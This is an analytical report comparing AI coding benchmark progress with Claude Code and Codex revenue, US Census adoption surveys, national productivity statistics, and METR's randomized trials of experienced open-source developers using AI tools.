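Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025. By mid-July its run rate exceeded $200 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* (2025) reports that the run rate had passed $1 billion by early December, and Anthropic (2026) reported over $2.5 billion on February 12, 2026. The later figures in the table are estimates from DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude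 Code了吗？* (2026), which cites the tracking firm TickerTrends for July and August. The last column uses Anthropic's total run rate, mostly from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) and Clubic's *Ça nous a surpris* (2026).

| Date | Selected model releases | Claude Code's run rate | Share of Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude 4 (May) | Over $0.2 billion | 5% |
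| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | Over $1 billion | 11% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | Over $2.5 billion | 18% |
| End of March 2026 | | Over $6 billion | 20% |
| End of April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Over $10 billion | 23% |
| End of July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | $14.4 billion | 22% |

Claude Code's revenue doubled about every two months in the second half of 2025, and about every five to six weeks between mid-February and the end of April 2026. It then grew about 40% in three months. In the four weeks to August 10 it grew 5.2%, equivalent to 1.9x a year. METR's time horizon doubled every three to four and a half months over roughly the same period, so spending on Claude Code first grew much faster than the benchmark trend and then much more slowly. The revenue figures switch from company statements to outside estimates, which may exaggerate the swing, but Anthropic's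 total revenue run rate also grew slowly in August and September.

Claude Code contributed about a quarter of the $21 billion increase in Anthropic's run rate between the end of 2025 and early April 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's revenue surge reportedly fuels talk of trillion-dollar valuation* attributes the growth mainly to Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic's revenue from everything except Claude Code roughly tripled. Some of that revenue also came from programming, because other companies build coding tools on Anthropic's models, but the amount is not clear from these figures.

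The annualized revenue of Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, rose tenfold to $500 million between November 2024 and June 2025. Cursor pays Anthropic to use its models, so adding the two companies' revenues would count some of the money twice. Cursor's revenue can be added to Claude Code's, since both come from the people and firms that use the tools, and the combined figure was about $700 million in mid-2025.

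The dated figures for Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, are user counts. Huxiu's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) reports that weekly users rose from about 600,000 in early 2026 to more than 5 million on June 3, and DoNews puts the number at 20 million in late August. These counts are a poor guide to spending because OpenAI gave away free use, about a fifth of the users in June were not developers, and the company's July milestones combined Codex with ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. Revenue from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, would also be hard to interpret because Copilot benefits from Microsoft's existing sales channels, as Huxiu notes, and so could sell well even without the best model.

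### Coding's share of AI use

In usage reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released in September 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of Claude use but less than 8% of ChatGPT use, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic usage data shows economic divide* (2025). Coding's share of Claude use had stayed near 36% for eight months, according to Mynavi News' *AI普及に経済力が影響か、日本は総使用量で4位も1人当たりの分析では20位圏外* (2025), so coding grew no faster than other uses.

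Programmers asked AI for less debugging and more new code. Across all kinds of work, the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39%. Anthropic attributes this to better models and growing trust in them. A better model can therefore change how people use AI without changing coding's share of that use.

Coding probably accounts for a larger share of AI spending than of AI use. ITHome's *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法* (2026) reports from Anthropic's filing that, among Claude Enterprise customers who use Claude Code, the top 5% by spending pay about 20 times as much a month as an ordinary customer who doesn't use it. This compares the top of one group with the middle of another, so it overstates the typical difference. But agents use far more tokens than chats do, and Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that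 non-coding users of Claude Enterprise average less than $75 a month.

### Why spending should respond quickly in software

In a typical programming benchmark, a model has to change some code until a set of tests passes, and customers use coding agents for much the same work. According to DoNews, programmers also already work at a computer, with clearly defined tasks and tests that show whether the AI has finished the job. Many programmers can choose their own tools, though large employers have begun to restrict that choice. A company can adopt coding agents with little reorganization, because their code can go through the same tests and reviews as code from an employee.

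Cheap checking matters because it lets people use a model that often fails. Suppose a job costs *h* to do by hand, an AI attempt costs *a*, checking the result costs *r*, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the person does the job by hand. The expected cost with AI is *a* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*h*, which is less than *h* when

*p* > (*a* + *r*)/*h*

Suppose a two-hour job costs $120 by hand and an AI attempt at it costs $6. A programmer who runs the tests and reads the main changes might spend $54 worth of time checking the result, so the attempt is worth making if it succeeds more than 50% of the time. A lawyer who has to reread a whole contract might spend $90 worth of time checking, and would need a success rate above 80%.

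Requiring a success rate of 80% instead of 50% greatly shortens the tasks a model can handle. METR's February estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 14.5 hours at 50% but only 63 minutes at 80%. If legal work were as hard for the model as METR's software tasks, and the cost ratios stayed the same for longer jobs, the programmer could profitably delegate jobs lasting nearly two working days, and the lawyer only jobs of about an hour. This assumes that checking catches every failure. The programmer would need a higher success rate if some bugs passed the tests and caused trouble later.

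### The threshold around Claude Opus 4.5

You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical level of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The break-even formula shows how steady progress could produce a sudden rise in spending. If most programming jobs become worth delegating at success rates near 50%, raising a model's success rate from 45% to 55% makes them all worth delegating at once. If the break-even rates are spread evenly between 10% and 95%, the same improvement adds only about an eighth of the jobs, and spending rises smoothly.

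Claude Code's revenue growth did not clearly change when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The run rate grew about fivefold between July and early December 2025, mostly before the release. Cursor had grown tenfold a year earlier, using weaker models. Claude Code's fastest growth began in February 2026, after Opus 4.6 came out. This may be because Opus 4.6 was a further improvement, or because programmers took time to hear about Opus 4.5.

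The jump in Anthropic's total revenue growth in the first quarter of 2026 is better evidence for a threshold. Revenue from outside Claude Code also tripled in about three months, so the fast-growing Claude Code becoming a larger part of the total cannot explain the surge. A threshold that made Claude more useful in many coding tools at once could explain it.

New users accounted for much of the early revenue growth. Between January 1 and February 12, 2026, the number of weekly Claude Code users doubled while its run-rate revenue slightly more than doubled, so spending per user rose little. Growth in users counts as diffusion, but better models may have caused it. For example, a programmer who rejected a coding agent in October may have subscribed in January because the new model could finish her tasks.

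You and Bye describe growth of this kind as a series of stacked S-curves. Each new level of ability opens a market that fills slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as potential users run out. DoNews gives the same explanation for Claude Code's summer slowdown, saying that it had already won over the programmers who were easiest to convert. If new levels arrive regularly and each opens a larger market, the curves add up to nearly exponential growth. But spending can flatten while benchmark scores continue to rise if the next level is far off.

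With a threshold, therefore, a one-point gain on a benchmark does not correspond to a fixed amount of revenue. A revenue forecast based on the relationship in 2025 would have been too low for the first half of 2026, and one based on the relationship in that half-year would have been too high for the third quarter. Revenue could still depend on ability throughout, but its growth in any single year would be a poor measure of how fast ability was improving.

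### Benchmark leaders and market leaders

Codex and Claude Code allow a closer comparison because they do similar work for similar users. According to Huxiu, in February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a general index of ability and beat it by more than 10% on core programming benchmarks. Yet Codex had fewer than a million weekly users in the first quarter, less than 25% of Claude Code's number, and Claude Code's revenue quadrupled between mid-February and the end of April.

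Huxiu blames Codex's slow start on the product around the model, including weak support for Windows. Companies already using another coding tool may also find it hard to switch. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts Claude Code's share of the enterprise coding market at 54% and notes that companies have built it into their automated systems for testing and releasing software. PitchBook expects benchmark leads to fade within 6 to 12 months, but it expects the difficulty of switching to last longer.

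Customers who can switch providers easily respond faster to new models. On the model marketplace OpenRouter, OpenAI's share of business spending relative to Anthropic rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after it released GPT-6 in September, then fell to the mid-30s. These figures come from a *Wall Street Journal* chart described in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a commentary hostile to OpenAI. The *Journal*'s sources also blame a poorly received successor, GPT-6.2, for the lack of growth in OpenAI's total run rate, which was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier.

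Spending can therefore move within weeks when customers judge a new model to be better, but their judgment does not always match the programming benchmarks. As with total revenue, combined spending on coding tools is a fairer test of progress than either company's sales, though it is still affected by new users, shortages of computing power and better software around the models.

### Spending on other kinds of work

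The two companies' accounts allow a rough comparison between coding and other uses. Coding was a small share of use at OpenAI in September 2025. OpenAI's run rate roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, while Anthropic's rose about thirteenfold. Coding can explain at most part of this difference, because Anthropic's smaller starting point and focus on businesses also contributed.

OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter adds some support. Its president, Greg Brockman, attributed the recovery to coding and work tools, including the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026). He said annualized revenue rose 70% during the quarter, while revenue from businesses doubled and now makes up most of the total. These figures imply that revenue from other customers rose by less than 50%. However, business revenue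 also comes from plenty of work other than programming, and Brockman has an interest in presenting his company's new products as the cause.

Anthropic's Cowork, released as a preview in January 2026, is a more direct comparison. Anthropic claims in its filing that early adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage. But Cowork had many more existing Claude customers to draw on at launch, and adoption does not measure spending. Non-coding users spend less than $75 a month on average, which suggests that office workers have adopted AI faster than they have found costly uses for it.

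Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), an investment newsletter, compares the customer case studies in the filing by industry. It finds impressive results in software, cybersecurity and life sciences, and weak ones elsewhere. Anthropic presumably chose its best examples, so the weak results are stronger evidence of limited gains in those industries. The life sciences results are hard to explain by how easily AI's work can be checked, since laboratory results can take months to verify. But each case study describes what one customer achieved, and the industry as a whole could still be spending little on AI.

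### Training for the work that sells

Coding revenue may also drive progress on coding benchmarks. AI developers have a strong reason to train their models for work that customers already pay for, and revenue pays for the computing power used to train the next model. Cursor's revenue was growing rapidly before Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, and The Decoder's *Anthropic triples revenue to $3 billion* reports that Anthropic optimized those models for generating code, which was already an important source of growth.

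Anthropic has a second reason to favour coding, because it uses Claude to build new versions of Claude. The value of its internal use, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026). In April, that value exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. Better coding models would therefore be worth training even without extra sales, provided they sped up Anthropic's own research.

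The progress in coding can be real even if this objection is correct. If AI developers train models on the jobs that customers pay for, higher scores on similar jobs should mean a more useful product. But those scores are then weaker evidence about other occupations, where developers have had less reason to train. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML V2, whose conditions recent training has probably not targeted, fits this concern.

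The order of events could help show whether ability drives spending or spending drives ability. If ability drives spending, sales should rise soon after a better model comes out, including among customers whose work the developer did not train for. If spending drives ability, scores should improve most in the kinds of work where sales had already grown. Both can happen at once, and then a simple correlation between scores and revenue would overstate how much an extra benchmark point adds to sales.

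## Surveys of adoption and national economic statistics

Anthropic's revenue grew 12x in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the share of US firms using AI grew about 1.5x a year. Both figures can be right because a firm that already uses AI can spend more without raising the adoption rate.

### The Census Bureau's three questions

The main official record of adoption is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the Bureau contacts 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a sample of 1.2 million, so each firm answers once every twelve weeks. The Bureau has changed its question about AI twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", which added work such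 as marketing. Since October 19, 2026, following a presidential order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", giving AI as the former name.

| Question | Period | Share of firms using AI | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing goods or services | September 2023 to late 2025 | 3.7% to about 10% | About 1.6x |
| Any business function | November 2025 to early October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | About 1.5x |
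| Any business function, "Super Intelligence" | October 2026 | 24.2%, then 25.0% | Too short to say |

The figures for the second and third questions come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which lists every round of the survey.

Joining the first two series would greatly overstate the growth in AI use. The Bureau's broader question immediately raised the share of firms using AI from about 10% in the autumn of 2025 to 17.3%, and the share reached 24.6% a year later. The wording therefore accounts for a factor of 1.7 in the apparent 2.5x increase, and firms taking up AI for only 1.4. The overstatement is larger for firms with at least 250 employees. In Willison's data, their share rose from about 12% in September 2025 to 40.7% in October 2026, an apparent increase of 3.4x. On the broader question alone, it rose from about 30% to 40.7% in eight months, or roughly 1.5x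 a year.

Individual rounds are also noisy. In early February 2026 the overall share fell from 18.9% to 17.5%, then recovered. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use declining among large companies, but the following year's data did not confirm a decline. The drop of 0.4 points when the Bureau introduced "Super Intelligence" is well within this noise, so the new wording seems to have had little effect on the answers.

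Averaged over several survey rounds, adoption grew at an annual rate of about 1.4x between November and April and 1.6x between April and September 2026. It was therefore rising faster during the summer, when Anthropic's revenue growth slowed, so firms were probably not losing interest in AI altogether.

The Census figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. A firm counts as a user even if only one employee uses AI, so 32% is not the share of workers who used it.

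Firms' plans partly predict their later use of AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months. Actual use over the following months was about 21% to 25%. Earlier predictions were less accurate. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study in which firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that adoption would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%.

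### Surveys of larger firms and of workers

Other surveys find much higher adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 41% of individual Americans used generative AI for work in November 2025. These surveys cover different kinds of respondents and define use differently, so growth rates are meaningful only within a series that asks the same kind of respondent the same question.

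Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) reports results from the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey. Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. That share grew 1.5x, the same as in the Census data. At smaller companies it stayed at 22%.

The share of McKinsey's respondents who reported a positive effect on profit from AI stayed at 37%. This is weaker evidence of stagnation than it seems, because the question covers only whether there was an effect, not its size. If AI had added 1% to a company's profit in 2025 and 5% in 2026, the company would have answered yes both times. Some of AI customers' gains also come at the expense of other firms. In the same survey, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product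 or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. This saves the organization money, but the software seller loses a sale.

### Why adoption has to slow down

The spread of a new technology usually follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as non-users become scarce. In the simplest version, the logistic curve,

growth rate of adoption = *r* × (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the share already using the technology and *r* is the growth rate when almost nobody does. At 1% adoption, growth is close to *r*. At 50% it is half of *r*, and at 90% it is a tenth. Growth falls in this way even if the technology keeps improving at the same pace. If some firms will never have a use for AI, the real ceiling is below 100% and growth slows sooner.

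Goldman Sachs has surveyed small businesses that went through its training programme, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 56% of them used AI in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 86% in 2026. Yearly growth in adoption fell from 1.38x to 1.12x, as it had to, because a second year at 1.38x would have taken adoption to 106%. Only 15% of the 2,473 owners in the latest survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations, so the other 85% could still use it more. These owners aren't representative of small businesses in general.

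Adoption can keep up with the benchmark rates only while few firms use AI, because it cannot exceed 100%. It is 25% in the Census data, which leaves room for two more doublings. If it doubled every four months, as METR's time horizon does on recent estimates, every firm in the country would use AI within eight months. Even at 1.5x a year, adoption would reach 100% in the spring of 2030.

The number of people using ChatGPT has a ceiling too, though a more distant one. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. The first two figures imply growth of about 3x a year, and the last two imply about 1.35x a year. Saturation or competition could have caused the slowdown. Since most of these people used the free version, the counts are a poor measure of spending.

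### More spending by existing customers

Revenue is the number of customers multiplied by their average spending, so it can keep growing even after adoption reaches 100%. Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% means, as The Indian Express explains, that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, after accounting for those who cut back or left.

Suppose the group had three customers, who spent $20, $30 and $50. The first leaves, the second still spends $30 and the third now spends $870. Retention is 900%, although only one customer increased its spending. If a new customer then spends $300, total revenue reaches $1,200, or 12 times the original $100, but retention stays at 900%.

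Those totals match Anthropic's actual growth rates. If its retention figure covers all customers and roughly the same period as the 12x growth in quarterly revenue, revenue from customers it already had a year earlier grew about 9x and made up about three-quarters of its total in the third quarter of 2026.

The 12.5x rise in the number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year fits this explanation. If every customer's spending had risen ninefold, anyone who spent more than about $11,100 in the first year would have passed $100,000 in the second. The count will also reach a limit eventually. Financial Express reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, already spend more than $100,000 a year, so the number of Fortune 500 companies in the count can't double again.

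Retention can still exaggerate growth in spending per user, because it treats each company as one customer. A bank that buys Claude for 100 employees one year and 900 the next spends nine times as much, even if each employee uses it no more than before. AI use has spread within the bank, but the Census Bureau counts the bank as one adopter in both years. Anthropic's retention also rises when a customer moves work from OpenAI to Anthropic.

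The two companies' combined recognized revenue, which such switching does not affect, grew 5.6x in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Dividing this by the 1.5x growth in the number of firms using AI implies that spending per firm rose about 3.7x. The estimate is rough because the revenue also comes from consumers and from other countries. But it suggests that firms new to AI account for a small part of revenue growth, and that spending per firm has grown quickly, though more slowly than the time horizon, which grows 6x to 8x a year in most recent estimates.

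That has plenty of room to continue. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

### AI in the productivity statistics

US labour productivity, or output divided by hours worked, grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The 3.6% reported in headlines is growth in the third quarter alone, converted to an annual rate.

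Neither figure shows a clear break. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Growth in the latest year is therefore close to the average for a period that began three years before ChatGPT's release. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI.

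A small number of industries produced most of the recent productivity gains, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City analysis cited by Fortune (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector, which includes software, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole.

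An effect of coding agents should appear first in the software industry, but faster productivity growth there could also come from selling AI. Carollo and colleagues report that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the industry's gross output. These companies have very high revenue per employee, so their growth could raise the industry's average even if no other software firm became more productive. Separating the two effects would require figures for the industry that exclude AI developers.

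Some researchers estimate AI's contribution to productivity from workers' reports of how much time it saves them. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* describes a survey whose results, when used in an economic model, implied a potential productivity gain of 1.1% by the second half of 2024 relative to 2022. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports a later estimate that put the time saved at 1.6% of all US work hours and the gain since ChatGPT's release at 1.3%.

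The estimated 1.1% productivity gain from AI built up over about two years, in which national productivity rose 3.9% in total, with growth of 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024. Fortune calls the 1.1% modest, but compares it with the annual rates rather than the two-year total. If the estimate is correct, AI produced more than a quarter of the growth over that period. The 1.1% is a potential gain, however, and depends on workers judging their time savings accurately and using the saved time productively.

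Executives report much less. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Companies are more positive in public. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that they increasingly mention AI when discussing productivity with investors, although AI's effect is not clear in national data.

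### How large an effect the data could detect

Statisticians revise productivity figures for years as better data arrive. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 80% of early revisions to quarterly growth have fallen between −1.0 and +1.3 percentage points. Longer-term revisions are larger. Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, compared first estimates for 2000 to 2015 with those published five years later and found that they differed by an average of 1.6 points, up or down. The latest figure of 3.6% could therefore easily be revised to 2% or 5%.

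Growth estimates are more accurate over longer periods because some of the errors cancel out. If the errors in different quarters were independent, the average error would be about 0.8 points for growth over one year and 0.5 points a year for growth over three years. Errors that affect several quarters in the same direction would cancel less.

Even perfect measurements wouldn't show how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Average productivity growth differed by 0.7 percentage points a year between the last two business cycles, and AI can't explain most of that difference. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* makes a similar point about recent years, in which output has grown faster than employment. The gap between the two growth rates has been at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

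An AI effect would thus have to reach roughly one percentage point a year for several years to stand out in the national figures. The St. Louis Fed's estimate of 1.1% over two years is below that threshold, as is the gain of about 0.5 points a year that executives expect.

A very large effect in one occupation could also go unnoticed in national statistics. Suppose programming accounts for 2% of national output and AI doubles what every programmer produces in an hour. National productivity would rise by 2%, or about 0.7 points a year if spread over three years. That is no more than the difference in productivity growth between the last two business cycles.

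The data can, however, rule out very fast growth in AI's benefit to the whole economy. If the 1.1% gain of late 2024 had doubled every year, it would have reached 4.4% by late 2026. It would have risen by about 2.2 points in the second year alone, slightly more than all the productivity growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded. If the gain had doubled every four months, as METR's time horizon has by recent estimates, it would have reached 70%. National productivity gains have not grown as fast as benchmark results, though most work in the economy is unlike the tasks METR uses.

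### Employment of young workers

Carollo and colleagues find small and inconsistent effects on the labour market so far. In Goldman Sachs's survey, 84% of small businesses using AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, while 6% said they had cut jobs because of it and 5% said they had added them.

Young workers may be an exception. In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. Young people in exposed jobs would be affected early if firms use AI for the simple tasks they once gave to beginners. But many of those jobs are in software, where higher interest rates or a correction after the pandemic hiring boom could also have reduced recruitment. Comparing exposed jobs with less exposed ones does not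 rule out these other causes if they mainly affect the exposed jobs.

National employment totals couldn't confirm or rule out a 19% shortfall among these young workers. If they made up 1% of all employment, the shortfall would lower the total by only about 0.2%, even if none of those affected found other work.

Employment is a poor measure of uplift. If AI lets each programmer do 1.5 times as much work and customers want 1.5 times as much software, the number of programmers stays the same. Firms may also stop hiring because they expect AI to take over certain tasks that it can't yet do. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected a 0.5% increase.

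## Randomized trials with experienced software developers

National statistics are too noisy to show how AI affects a single occupation. A randomized trial can isolate the effect because it randomly assigns which work people do with AI and which they do without it. METR began two such trials with programmers in 2025. The first found that AI slowed them down, while the follow-up found that it may have sped them up.

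### The early-2025 trial

Earlier experiments had often given every participant the same artificial task, such as writing a basic web server, and two of them found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. Becker and colleagues wanted to test AI on work that people would have done anyway. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the projects were 10 years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years.

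Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split anything longer than two hours into parts. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI for that task. If so, the developer could choose any AI tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, the developer could not use any generative AI.

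The developers usually recorded their screens as they worked. They submitted the finished code to the project for review, made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported the total time they had spent. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flip, producing more code with AI would not by itself count as a productivity gain.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but they were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. After correcting for this, Becker and colleagues estimated that AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

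The trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, rather than of using it. In the recordings that the researchers labelled, developers did not use AI in 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. If the same share held across all such tasks, and being allowed to use AI did not affect the time spent on tasks done without it, AI slowed the remaining tasks by about 23%.

### Believed and measured speed

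Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually increased it by 19%. Experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long, but they were wrong about how AI would affect completion times. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it.

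Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, says the study does not fully explain this gap. The screen recordings suggest a possible reason. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said working with AI took less effort. Work that feels easier may also feel faster, though the trial did not test this.

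In May 2026 METR knew of no other study that had both asked a group of programmers about their gains and measured those gains in a field experiment. The gap between reported and measured gains could therefore differ for other people or newer tools. This gap is still a reason for caution about any survey of speed-ups, including those that AI developers run among their own staff.

### Why AI may have slowed the developers down

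Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other nine. They describe the results as suggestive because 246 tasks are too few to test so many explanations separately.

The five likely causes of the slowdown are related. The developers expected too much of AI, so they probably used it on tasks where it did not help. They also knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, most reported making major changes to its code, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

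The developers' inexperience with the tools, a common objection, does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those who had slowed down about as much as the others, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. An unfamiliar editor does not explain the result either, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI.

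Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, which might mean that AI led them to do more than the task required. However, those who said their tasks had grown in this way were slowed down less, so the researchers left open whether this explains the slowdown.

One participant, who maintains a JavaScript imitation of a web browser, later published an account of 19 tasks, nine of them done with AI. The agent did not follow the project's conventions even when neighbouring files showed them, and it wrote code from memory of outdated web standards instead of reading the current ones. It also got stuck on simple jobs such as alphabetizing file names. A speed improvement expected to take 30 minutes took more than four hours with AI. Such cases are weak evidence by themselves, because the maintainer's forecasts were also far off without AI. One bug fix expected to take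 20 minutes took six minutes. But the maintainer found repetitive work more engaging with AI, without thinking it was faster, which fits the gap between developers' beliefs about their speed and the measurements.

### How far the result applies

The interval is wide, but it excludes the gains that the developers and the experts had forecast, since even its favourable end has tasks taking 2% longer with AI. High benchmark scores and popular tools were therefore not enough to make these experienced developers faster at work they knew well.

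The slowdown is consistent with METR's time-horizon estimates. The tasks took two hours on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, so by METR's estimates it would fail most tasks of that length. The tasks would count as even longer on METR's scale, which is based on how long newcomers take.

The trial's standard for finished work was also higher than a typical benchmark's. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of the required code, but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Code like that can pass a benchmark's automatic tests and still need a lot of work before a strict reviewer accepts it.

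Becker and colleagues considered their result compatible with large speed-ups on new projects or unfamiliar code, so it doesn't show that AI slows programmers in general. They also expected that more reliable systems could speed up even the developers they had studied. The trial didn't measure everything that matters to an employer, and Rush points out that time is only one aspect of productivity. If a developer takes 19% longer with AI but finishes less tired, both the developer and the employer might still prefer using it.

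### The follow-up and its missing developers

METR started a follow-up to its early-2025 trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the follow-up's design. The data cover more than 800 tasks by 57 developers on 143 projects. Ten of the developers had taken part in the earlier trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

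| Group | Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| 10 returning developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, but METR (2026) considers bias a bigger problem than noise. Agents such as Claude Code spread during 2025, and more of the developers who expected the most from AI refused to join a trial that required them to do half their work without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI.

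METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but that lower pay contributed. The pay cut complicates comparisons with the early-2025 trial, because a developer who turned down $50 might have accepted $150.

Task time had become hard to record. If a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result, the task has taken an hour but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. If the same task would take 50 minutes by hand, AI either increased the time by 20% or reduced it by 60%, depending on which time the developer reports. METR could not resolve this ambiguity from its forms for people who ran several agents at once.

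Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was. Others said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

### How withheld tasks bias the estimate

An invented example shows how large the effect of withheld tasks can be. A developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI adds 10% to the time on six of them and halves it on the other four.

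| Tasks submitted to the trial | Time by hand | Time with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 hours | 17.2 hours | −14% |
| Seven, withholding three that AI would halve | 14 hours | 14.2 hours | +1% |
| Six, withholding all four | 12 hours | 13.2 hours | +10% |

The same developer with the same AI would appear to gain 14% or lose 10%, depending only on which tasks the trial includes. Randomization doesn't correct for this, because it makes the two conditions comparable only among the tasks the developer submits.

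The bias depends on developers knowing which tasks AI will speed up. If AI would not have helped with the tasks they withhold, the estimate hardly changes. There is some reason to doubt their judgement, since developers in the early-2025 trial were wrong about AI's average effect. METR's view that the true speed-up is larger therefore relies partly on the kind of belief that proved unreliable in its earlier trial.

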